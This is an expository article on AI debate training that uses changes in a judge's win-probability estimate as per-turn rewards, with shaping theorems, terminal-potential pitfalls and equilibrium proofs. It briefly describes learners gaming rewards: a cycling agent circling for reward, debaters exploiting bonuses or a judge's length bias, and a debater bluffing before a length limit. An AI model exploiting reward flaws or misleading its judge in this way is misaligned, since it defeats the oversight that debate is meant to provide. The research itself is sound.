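# Using a judge's win-probability estimates as per-turn rewards in AI debate training

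## Debate training and the problem of a single reward at the end

AI debate is a way to train models on questions whose answers are hard for people to check. Two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or another model. The judge picks a winner, and training makes each model more likely to win future debates. A judge who could not have answered the question alone may still be able to tell which side's arguments held up against the other's objections, which makes debate attractive for supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

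A debate can have many speeches, but the judge's decision produces only one reward, at the end. The learning algorithm must determine from that one number which speeches to encourage. One possible remedy is to ask the judge after every speech how likely each side is to win, and to use the change in that estimate as the debaters' reward. The idea comes from reward shaping, a technique in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

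### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the game in five steps. First, both models see a question. Each then states an answer, possibly the same one. Next, the models take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. Finally, the payoff is zero-sum, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss, and each model tries to maximize its own probability of winning. Many implementations give the winner 1 and the loser 0, which makes the total 1 instead of 0 but doesn't change how either model should play. The models learn by self-play, in which a model practices against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did to master Go.

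The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope, both models will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. They also proved that, with a fast algorithm in place of the human judge, optimal debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who simply checks a proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Because both arguments concern optimal play, any change to the reward raises the question of whether it also changes the equilibria.

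The debaters in the 2018 experiment didn't learn, so the problem of a single reward at the end didn't arise. Two players argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players chose each pixel by tree search, playing out 10,000 continuations before every move to estimate how much a pixel would help them. A language model has far too many possible speeches to search this way, so it has to learn from the debates actually run during training.

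### What a verdict leaves out

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where the judge should go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Suppose the debate stops there and the judge picks Bob. The probabilities in this table are invented to fit the story. Before anyone speaks, the judge gives Alice an even chance of winning.

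| Speech | Judge's probability that Alice wins | Change | Speaker's reward from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: Alaska | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 2. Bob: Bali | 0.30 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 3. Alice: the passport won't arrive | 0.80 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4. Bob: expedited service takes two weeks | 0.15 | −0.65 | 1 |

Based on the verdict, Alice gets no reward for either speech and Bob gets the full reward for both. But Alice's passport objection was a strong move that turned a debate Alice was losing into one Alice looked likely to win, and Bob's opening had a flaw that Bob only just managed to fix. If Bob hadn't known about expedited service, the same first three speeches would have earned the opposite rewards.

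This is an instance of the credit assignment problem, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) attributes to the long delay between actions and their effects on reward. A learner that sees only verdicts will still eventually pick up that good objections appear more often on the winning side, but this might take a very large number of debates. Schulman and colleagues explain that the learning signal gets noisier as episodes get longer, because the effect of any one action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. In a debate, half of those other actions come from an opponent who is also changing.

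Li (2026) makes the same complaint about language models that work alone, arguing in *AgentOPSD* that spreading one outcome-based score over a long interaction is too coarse to isolate the few decisions that determine success. The debate training runs published in 2026 nonetheless base rewards on the verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which Alice's reward is the share of judge votes for Alice, and Bob's is the remainder. When Alice also makes a rebuttal, it earns the same reward as the opening solution.

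### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which a player has to act. In a debate, the state is the question plus the transcript so far, and an action is one whole speech. *SPIRAL* (2025), a framework for training language models on two-player games, also treats each complete response as one action, and it sets every reward before the end of the game to zero. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is how likely the model is to produce each possible speech from a given transcript.

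The return is the total reward from some point onward. Many formulations include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². A debate of a few speeches hardly needs a discount, since a win counts the same whether it takes four speeches or six. The examples below therefore set γ to 1, which removes it from the formulas.

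The value of a state is the average return a player gets from that state onward. When the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Alice's value at any point in the debate is the probability that Alice wins. A judge who states that probability is therefore estimating the quantity that reinforcement learning algorithms usually train a separate network to predict.

### The cyclist who went in circles

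Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards to guide it before the original reward arrives. It is easy to do badly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because each lap earned it a reward for the stretch towards the goal and no penalty for the stretch back.

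*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016) that also quotes the bicycle result, has an example in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With an added bonus of 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist gains 1 point by going forward and back. Nothing limits the number of repetitions, so the cyclist can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

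The fix is to subtract 3 points for every step back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus. One way to guarantee that bonuses and penalties cancel like this is to assign each state a number, called its potential, and reward the learner with the new state's potential minus the old state's. These rewards sum to zero whenever the learner returns to the state where it began. With a discount factor γ, the reward becomes γ times the new potential minus the old one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, under conditions that matter a good deal at the end of a debate.

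Debaters could also exploit a poorly designed bonus. If Alice received a bonus whenever the judge's estimate of her win probability rose, but no penalty when it fell, she could concede a point in one speech and retract the concession in the next, earning a reward for regaining win probability she had given up on purpose.

### Three ways to use the change

The proposal is to make the judge's running estimate the potential. Write $p_t$ for the judge's probability, after speech $t$, that debater A wins. The per-turn reward for A is then

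$$p_t - p_{t-1},$$

and for B it is the same number with the sign reversed. In the vacation debate, where Alice is A, the passport objection is worth +0.50 to Alice and Bob's answer to it is worth +0.65 to Bob. Which of these numbers should also count for or against the player who was not speaking is a separate choice.

So far this only defines a number. It could be used in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because the formula is the same in each.

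The change in the judge's win-probability estimate can be added to the reward for the verdict. Alice still gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, but she also gets the change after each turn as guidance. This is reward shaping in the strict sense, and it is the use the 1999 theorem covers.

The changes in the judge's estimate can also replace the verdict as the whole reward. They add up to the last estimate minus the first, because everything in between cancels. For Alice that is 0.15 − 0.50, or −0.35. The debaters can't affect the starting estimate, so this scheme in effect rewards them for how confident the judge is in their side at the end. That is a different objective from winning. A debater who moves the judge from 0.50 to 0.95 gets nine times the reward of one who moves the judge from 0.50 to 0.55, although both would win. The two objectives are the same only if the last estimate has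 to equal the verdict.

The last possibility leaves the reward alone and uses the change in the judge's estimate inside the learning algorithm, as an estimate of the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behavior from the same state. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The algorithm has to estimate the advantage, and a standard estimate is the immediate reward plus the change in estimated value. With no reward before the verdict and the judge's estimate used as the value, this equals $p_t - p_{t-1}$ on every turn except the last. The estimate is biased unless the values are right. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more data averages noise away, but a biased estimate can lead the algorithm to settle on a poor policy however much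 data it gets.

The passport objection shows how much these uses can differ. If the change in the judge's estimate is used as the advantage, the objection gets a weight of +0.50, and training makes it more likely even though Alice lost. If the change is added to the verdict, Alice still receives +0.50 immediately, but many algorithms credit a speech with all the rewards that follow it, and here the later ones more than cancel the +0.50. Schulman and colleagues show that shaped rewards from any state onward sum to the original return minus that state's potential. For the objection, the sum is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, assuming that the potential drops to zero when the debate ends and that Alice also bears the changes Bob causes. In this debate, the same judge's estimates would therefore encourage the objection in one design and discourage it in the other. An engineer who adds the change to the reward,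 expecting each speech to be credited only for its own effect, may not get that result.

### What researchers have tried so far

As of December 2026, no published run appears to have trained debaters against each other with the change in a judge's win probability as the per-turn reward, in any of these three forms, although the components exist separately.

Judges already gave running estimates in the human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They stated a probability for each answer on every turn, and the debaters could see it, but the debaters' scores depended only on the final one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models that learned from the judge's confidence in a speaker's side. This signal is the level of confidence rather than the change in it, so a debater with the easier side starts out ahead.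 In *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (2020), Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues had two agents argue over whether a statement in a database was true, and the judge scored each argument without considering the earlier ones. An argument that repeats an earlier one would therefore keep its full score, whereas it should barely move a running estimate.

Researchers have so far used per-turn rewards for changes to train models that have no opponent. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching, and rewards each turn by the change in support for the likely final answers. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader for the shift in a listener's attitude after each argument. It treats every turn as a separate training problem because optimizing over the whole conversation proved difficult, so an argument gets no reward for setting up a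 later one.

The closest match is a persuasion experiment from October 2026. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade a simulated listener and rewarded it each turn for the change in the listener's attitude. They measured attitude from the probabilities the listener model gave to "yes" and "no" on three questions. On 120 new scenarios, the persuader trained with both these per-turn rewards and a final reward got full agreement 52.5% of the time, against 35.8% with the final reward alone and 19.2% with the per-turn rewards alone. The persuader trained only on per-turn rewards often improved the listener's attitude without getting a commitment. Adding per-turn rewards to the final reward therefore worked much better than replacing it in this experiment, but unlike in debate, no second model was trying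 to undo each gain.

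## The reward formula and what happens on the last turn

The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns a single learner in a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which the current state and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. With Φ for the potential, the shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

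The designer can pick any potential Φ without knowing how the task works. A bad choice may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. This makes the result attractive for debate, where the judge's estimates will sometimes be wrong.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$. Adding up the shaping rewards, each with its discount, gives

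$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Arriving at $s_1$ adds γΦ($s_1$), and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. This cancellation, called telescoping, happens at every intermediate state, so only −Φ($s_0$) and $\gamma^N$Φ($s_N$) remain. The learner can't influence Φ($s_0$), because the episode starts there before it acts. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^N$Φ($s_N$) shrinks towards zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

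The proof in Klassen's slides uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$ gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, so the shaped value of each action is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in a state, the best action stays the same. The subtraction works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. This matters in practice because real training runs never reach the exact optimum.

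None of this guarantees faster learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal value of each state, which should be the ideal potential, on a 25-by-25 grid. A learner that initially valued every action at 0 learned quickly, although its performance took a while to settle. Learners that started with values of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, even though the optimal policy was the same in every run.

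### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not a difference of potentials, someone can construct a task in which it changes the best policy, so a designer who knows nothing more about the task can't rule out a suboptimal policy. Such a reward may still do no harm in the task at hand. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several that are safe under extra conditions.

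Knowing a little about the task often doesn't expand the set of safe additions to the reward, though. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, considered designers who know that certain moves are impossible, such as teleporting across a maze, but don't know where the walls are. They proved that, for tasks that continue forever, differences of potentials are still the only safe additions, provided the learner might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

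In a debate, every per-turn bonus has the required form. A transcript only grows, so exactly one sequence of speeches leads to any given transcript, and its potential can be defined as the sum of the bonuses so far. With γ at 1, each bonus is then a difference of potentials. For example, if a designer gives debater A a reward of 0.1 for every source A cites, the potential of a transcript is 0.1 times the number of A's citations in it. Jenner and colleagues point out a similar degenerate case, in which at most one path connects any two states and so every reward function passes the test of depending only on where a path starts and ends.

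Rewarding A for citations changes how it should argue. The change comes from the term for the final state, which here equals 0.1 times the number of citations in the finished debate. A debate ends after a few speeches, too soon for this term to become negligible. The bonus would be harmless if all of it were subtracted by the end. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method, generalized reward matching, that does this for arbitrary bonuses, as long as each subtraction concerns only bonuses the learner has already received. In debate, the guarantee that a bonus won't change A's best strategy therefore depends entirely on how the designer handles the ending.

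### A debate from first estimate to verdict

The potential here is the judge's running estimate $p_t$ that A wins, and γ is 1. For now, the opponent, B, is a fixed part of A's environment, so only A is learning. The example uses one of the formats that Kenton and colleagues trained with, in which A gives a solution, B criticizes it and A replies. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Potential before and after | Reward from verdict | Shaping reward | Total for A |
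|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's solution | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| B's critique | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| A's rebuttal | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Verdict: A wins | 0.65 → 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +0.35 |
| Sum | | 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

With $z$ for the verdict, A's total is

$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + (p_3 - p_2) + (z - p_3) = z - p_0.$$

If A had lost, the last reward would have been −0.65 and the total −0.50. The total reward for a win is exactly 1 higher than for a loss, as it is when the verdict is the only reward.

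The fourth row includes −0.65, even though A wins at that step, because the finished debate has potential zero. As Müller and Kudenko explain, each shaping reward subtracts the potential that the previous one added. No reward follows the last step, so the last step must not add any potential.

The verdict isn't a speech, so a trainer who wants one reward per speech has to add the verdict's reward to the rebuttal's. The rebuttal then earns 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, which equals 1 − 0.40. The estimate of 0.65 cancels out, so the trainer can save a call to the judge by not asking for an estimate after the final speech.

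The timing of the first estimate matters too. The total reward is $z - p_0$, and $p_0$ is harmless only if A can't affect it. In this format, A's first move is to write the solution. If the trainer first consults the judge after that move, the total becomes $z - p_1$, and A does affect $p_1$. A solution that the judge rates at 0.8 and that wins 80% of the time then earns zero on average, and so does one that the judge rates at 0.4 and that wins 40% of the time, so A no longer has an incentive to write the better solution. To avoid this, the trainer needs an estimate from before the solution exists, or a fixed number such as 0.5. In the human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges stated a probability before either debater had written anything, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, so a fixed 0.5 would have been close to most of them.

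### Two goals with different potentials

The undiscounted version of the 1999 theorem, as Klassen's slides present it, assumes that every episode ends in the same state, so the final potential is always the same. Many implementations, however, treat final states as distinct, each with its own potential.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong. A learner in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two goals, and both moves end the episode. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner should go to the second, which has the higher reward. With shaping, the first goal is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the first looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. When γ is 1, the first is worth 1,000 and the second 110.

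The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, which makes the two goals worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ also proved that, without discounting, any constant works if it is the same in every final state, because it is then added exactly once to each episode's return. With discounting, a constant $C$ at the end of an episode of $N$ steps adds $\gamma^N C$ to the return, so only zero is safe when episodes vary in length.

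Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the final step. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the same imbalance can exist between the states just before the two goals.

This is also the mistake a debate trainer is most likely to make. The natural way to write the code is to give A each change in the estimate as a reward, then add 1 or 0 for the verdict. In the example above, A would receive 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.15 instead of 0.50. The total is now $z + p_T - p_0$, where $p_T$ is the estimate after the last speech. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) traces the problem with leftover terms like $p_T$ to the learner's ability to affect its final state. Debaters have a great deal of this ability, since their task is to move the judge's final estimate.

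### A safe win against a spectacular one

To see what the leftover estimate does, suppose the judge starts by giving A a 0.50 chance of winning and rules for whichever side is above 0.5 at the end. A can choose strategy X, which always raises that estimate to 0.55, or strategy Y, which raises it to 1.0 nine times in ten and lowers it to 0 otherwise.

| Strategy | Probability of winning | Average final estimate | Total with terminal potential zero | Total with final estimate left in |
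|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

X never loses, and it scores higher than Y under both the verdict alone and the correct shaping reward. Leaving the final estimate in the sum makes Y score higher, and it would do so even if Y won only 78% of its debates. Giving the shaping reward a smaller weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it. At a tenth of the weight, Y would have to win about 96% of its debates to score higher than X.

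The example depends on the judge reporting 0.55 and then ruling for A every time, so the estimate reflects its confidence in A's case rather than a prediction of its own ruling. If the final estimate were an accurate forecast of the verdict, its average would equal A's probability of winning, and leaving it in would double A's payoff without changing how the strategies rank. Setting the terminal potential to zero preserves that ranking whether or not the forecast is accurate.

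The same doubling occurs when the verdict is itself the final probability. The faulty total is then $p_T + p_T - p_0 = 2p_T - p_0$, and the correct total is $p_T - p_0$, but both rank all strategies in the same order. Kenton and colleagues come close to this case because they reward A with its share of the votes from eight samples of the judge, which is close to a probability. If they also computed running estimates from votes, failing to set the last one to zero would only rescale the part of the reward that depends on the debate.

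Even rescaling the debate reward can matter when the total reward includes other terms. Kenton and colleagues subtract a penalty when a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit. Doubling the debate reward halves the relative weight of that penalty. In their preliminary runs without limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers.

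The exception also requires the verdict to be a linear function of the final probability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Under this rule, a debater who always ends at 0.5 scores −1.00, while one who ends at 0.8 half the time and 0.3 the other half averages −1.03. Adding the final probability to each score changes the averages to −0.50 and −0.48, which puts the second debater ahead.

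Some designers leave the terminal potential in on purpose. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, note that when the only reward is for reaching a goal, setting the terminal potential to zero gives every failed episode the same return, however close it came. In debate, A would likewise get $-p_0$ for every loss, however narrow. Cipollone and colleagues wanted the guidance from the shaping to last longer, so they trained two learners on the same experience. One chose the actions and received the rewards distorted by the terminal potential. They kept the policy of the other, which received the original rewards. Their proof requires an algorithm that can learn the best policy from another policy's actions. A debate trainer couldn't copy this arrangement directly, because the policy-gradient methods common in language-model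 training learn mainly from the current policy's own output.

### Plain differences with a discount

Training code often has a discount factor slightly below 1 as a default setting. The correct shaping reward is then $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$. A trainer who keeps using the plain change, $p_{t+1} - p_t$, loses the cancellation, and Grześ names this very formula as one that does not preserve the optimal policy in general. For the debate with three speeches and a verdict, A's discounted total is

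$$\gamma^3 z - p_0 + (1-\gamma)\big(p_1 + \gamma p_2 + \gamma^2 p_3\big).$$

The first two terms are the discounted verdict and a constant. The rest is extra reward for being ahead after each speech, weighted most heavily toward the early speeches.

Two more invented strategies show how the extra reward can change which strategy scores higher when γ = 0.9. A bold opening keeps the judge's estimate at 0.9 after each of the three speeches but wins only 60% of the time. A slow build keeps the estimate at 0.3 until the verdict but wins 80% of the time. The discounted verdict contributes 0.44 for the bold opening and 0.58 for the slow build. The extra reward adds 0.24 and 0.08, for totals of 0.68 and 0.66 before subtracting $p_0$. The bold opening therefore has the higher total, although it loses twice as often. With γ = 0.99 the error is much smaller, and the same difference in early estimates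 would make up for less than 2 percentage points of winning probability. If the judge's estimates were accurate forecasts, their average for each strategy would equal its winning probability, and the extra reward wouldn't change the order.

Language models also sometimes omit the discount correction when they write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that nothing requires these functions to include it, so the invariance guarantee doesn't apply to them.

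The correct discounted formula has its own problem, which Müller and Kudenko point out. When potentials are positive, a small enough improvement earns a negative reward. With γ = 0.95, moving the judge from 0.80 to 0.84 earns 0.95 × 0.84 − 0.80, or −0.002, and holding the judge at 0.80 earns −0.04 per turn. These amounts cancel by the end of the debate, but they make a confusing signal for any single speech. Setting γ to 1 avoids both problems.

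### Debates that stop at different lengths

With γ at 1 and a terminal potential of zero, A's total is $z - p_0$ however many speeches there are, so neither side can gain shaping reward by prolonging the debate or cutting it short. By contrast, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer episodes. A penalty per step can favor shorter ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge chose when to stop and lost 0.05 points for each extra round, but the researchers deliberately did not penalize the debaters for length. Such a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing badly.

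When the judge can stop at any point, the same transcript may be the end of one debate and the middle of another. Under Grześ's rule, the potential therefore depends on the episode. It is zero if the debate stopped there and the usual estimate if it continued. After each speech, the trainer waits to see whether the judge stops before assigning A's reward. If the judge continues, A gets the new estimate minus the previous one. If the judge stops, A gets the verdict minus the previous estimate.

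The rule also covers debates that hit a length limit before the judge has ruled. Suppose A has bluffed the judge up to 0.9 and B is about to expose the bluff. If the trainer leaves the last estimate in place, A can keep the debate going until the limit and keep 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.40. If the trainer sets the potential to zero, A ends with −0.50, the same as for a loss. Whether an unfinished debate should count as a loss for A is a question about the original reward, not about shaping, and a trainer may prefer to have the judge rule on the transcript as it stands.

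Adding $p_t - p_{t-1}$ to the verdict reward, with the last turn handled correctly, preserves the original game's incentives, including the bad ones. A debater rewarded only for the verdict gains by producing a sudden swing that a hasty judge will act on, and the added term leaves that incentive exactly as strong. In 33% of the human judges' mistakes in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the other debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

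## Why the guarantee survives two-player zero-sum play

So far, only debater A has been learning, while its opponent, B, has stayed fixed. In self-play, B learns too, and B's rewards also come from the judge's estimates. The best way for A to argue then depends on how B argues, so A has no single best policy for the shaping to preserve. The guarantee instead applies to the set of Nash equilibria, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged. For a debate, the proof takes only a few lines.

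### Subtracting the same number everywhere

Let A's potential be $p_t$ and B's be $-p_t$. Set both to zero when the debate ends, and use no discount. With $z$ for the verdict, the rewards in any one debate add up to

$$\text{A: } z - p_0 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1 - z) + p_0.$$

The two totals still sum to 1, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If a trainer instead uses B's own win probability, $1 - p_t$, as B's potential, B's total is $p_0 - z$ and the two totals sum to 0, which doesn't change how either debater should play.

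Now write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for A's probability of winning when A plays strategy σ and B plays strategy τ. Shaping lowers A's total by $p_0$ in every debate, so it lowers the average by $p_0$ as well. If A switches from σ to σ′ while B keeps playing τ, A's gain in the shaped game is

$$[u(\sigma', \tau) - p_0] - [u(\sigma, \tau) - p_0] = u(\sigma', \tau) - u(\sigma, \tau).$$

The same cancellation applies to B. Any change of strategy that was worth 3 percentage points of winning probability before shaping is worth the same afterwards. Each debater therefore has the same best responses to any given opponent, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the shaped game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the original.

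The proof assumes that neither debater can affect the judge's starting estimate, $p_0$. This estimate can differ between questions, because the trainer picks the questions and the average shift in reward is the same for every strategy. The proof also assumes that A's reward includes the drops in the estimate caused by B's speeches. If each debater were rewarded only for its own turns, the intermediate estimates would no longer cancel.

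The equation holds for every pair of strategies, in equilibrium or not. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) uses the Nash gap to measure how far a pair is from equilibrium. The gap is A's payoff from its best reply to B, minus A's payoff when B makes its best reply to A. Both payoffs fall by $p_0$, so the gap stays the same.

### A two-by-two debate

Suppose A can rest its case on evidence or on logic, and B can attack either one. The numbers are hypothetical probabilities that A wins.

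| | B attacks the logic | B attacks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A relies on evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A relies on logic | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If either side is predictable, the other can exploit it. If A always relied on evidence, B would always attack the evidence and A would win only 30% of the time. In equilibrium, A chooses each approach half the time, which gives A a 50% chance of winning against either attack. B attacks the logic two thirds of the time, which gives A the same 50% chance with either approach.

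With $p_0 = 0.5$, shaping changes the four entries to 0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. A's half-and-half mix now earns 0 against either attack, and B's mix still makes A's two approaches equally good. The equilibrium is therefore the same.

Now suppose the trainer instead gives A a bonus of 0.2 for relying on evidence, perhaps to encourage citations. The first row becomes 0.8 and 0.5. If B kept its old mix, A would earn 0.7 by relying on evidence and 0.5 by relying on logic, so it would always choose evidence. B must therefore attack evidence more often, and in the new equilibrium it attacks logic only one third of the time. A's mix is still half and half, because the bonus doesn't affect which attack works better against which approach. A trainer who watched only A would see no change. But the new pair of mixes is not an equilibrium of the real debate, because A wins 50% of the time and could win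 60% against B's new mix by always relying on logic.

In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proved that, among rules that transform each payoff separately, the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add an amount that depends only on what the other players do. This rules out a bonus to A for A's own choice of row. It allows a bonus to A for B's choice of column, but in a zero-sum game the same amount must be subtracted from B's payoff, which penalizes B for B's own choice. If the payoffs must keep a constant total, the only changes left are rescaling the whole game and adding a constant, and shaping with the judge's estimate only adds a constant.

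### The general theorems

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that shaping preserves the equilibria of any stochastic game, the multi-player version of a Markov decision process. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's returns with and without shaping over the same sequence of events always differ by the potential of the starting state. A deviation that didn't raise its return before shaping therefore still doesn't. The result holds however many agents receive shaping, so a trainer could shape only A's rewards and reward B only for the verdict.

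Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result, allowed each player a different potential, and extended the 1999 converse to games with several players. In their counterexample for rewards that are not differences of potentials, one player can reach a state directly or by a detour. Suppose the detour collects 0.2 more in bonuses and the direct route earns 0.1 more in original reward. The player should go directly, but the bonuses lead it to take the detour. A debate has no such detours, because each transcript can be reached by only one sequence of speeches. Again only the final potential matters, and Lu and colleagues set it to zero.

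Shaping in a debate also preserves a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating from any state onward, including states that equilibrium play never reaches. This holds because A's remaining rewards after a transcript with estimate $p_t$ add up to $z - p_t$, and by then neither debater can change $p_t$.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a good potential is each state's value under equilibrium play. In a debate, that would be A's probability of winning if both sides argued perfectly from that point on. A learner could then pick the best speech by looking only at the immediate shaped reward. A perfect debater would never earn a positive reward for a speech under this potential, because the best available speech keeps the probability where it is and any other speech lowers it. Computing this potential requires solving the game, so the judge's estimate is an approximation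 at best.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) gives a weaker-looking condition that is less useful for debate. It proves that the equilibria survive replacing the original reward with a learned one if both rewards rank all possible sequences of events in the same order. The theorem assumes that nothing is random, but a model that samples its speeches is random from its opponent's point of view. With randomness, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. For example, the judge's final probability and its logarithm rank all debates identically but can favor different strategies.

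### Transcripts as states, and what they leave out

These theorems require a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. The full transcript meets this requirement for the speeches. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that once the question, the facts and the two answers are fixed, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game of perfect information, like chess, because each debater has seen every earlier argument. The theorems still apply when debaters take turns, because only one player's action then matters in each state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that a potential must depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. The judge's estimate meets this condition even though it changes with what B says, because B's speeches are already in the transcript when the judge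 reads it.

Kovařík and Carey treat the choice of answers as a separate game that comes before the arguments, which gives another reason to ask for the first estimate early. If the trainer asks only after both debaters have named their answers, the shift depends on the pair of answers but not on how the debaters argue. The equilibria of the argument game would stay the same, but both debaters could lose their incentive to choose good answers, just as A could lose its incentive to write a good solution.

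Real debaters also know things that the transcript doesn't show. Language models may reason privately before they speak, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters read a background text that the judge can't see. The transcript then doesn't fully describe a debater's situation, and if the two sides know different things, the game no longer has perfect information.

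The algebra still holds when debaters have private information because it uses only the judge's estimates from a single debate, which cancel regardless of the hidden reasoning behind the speeches. After averaging over debates, including the random evidence each side receives, the rewards still shift the expected return of every pair of strategies by the same amount. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) provides a suitable framework that separates what everyone can observe, such as the bets in poker, from what each player knows, such as their own cards. The judge's estimate is a potential on the public part of the debate. Devlin and Kudenko likewise expected their result to extend to games with hidden information, using potentials that depend on observations instead of full states.

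The judge can also change during training. Bahrpeyma notes that the equilibria survive a changing potential as long as the amount added on arriving at a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it. A debate trainer can meet this condition by storing each estimate and using it for both the addition and the subtraction. If the trainer instead updates the judge mid-debate and queries it again about the same transcript, any difference between the two estimates stays in the total reward.

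### Which equilibrium the learners find

Both theorems compare payoffs, but they do not determine which outcome learning reaches. For example, in a small coordination game, two agents share every reward. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents choose a or b at the same time, earning 10 if they match and losing 10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: the safe route, matching on a, and matching on b. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

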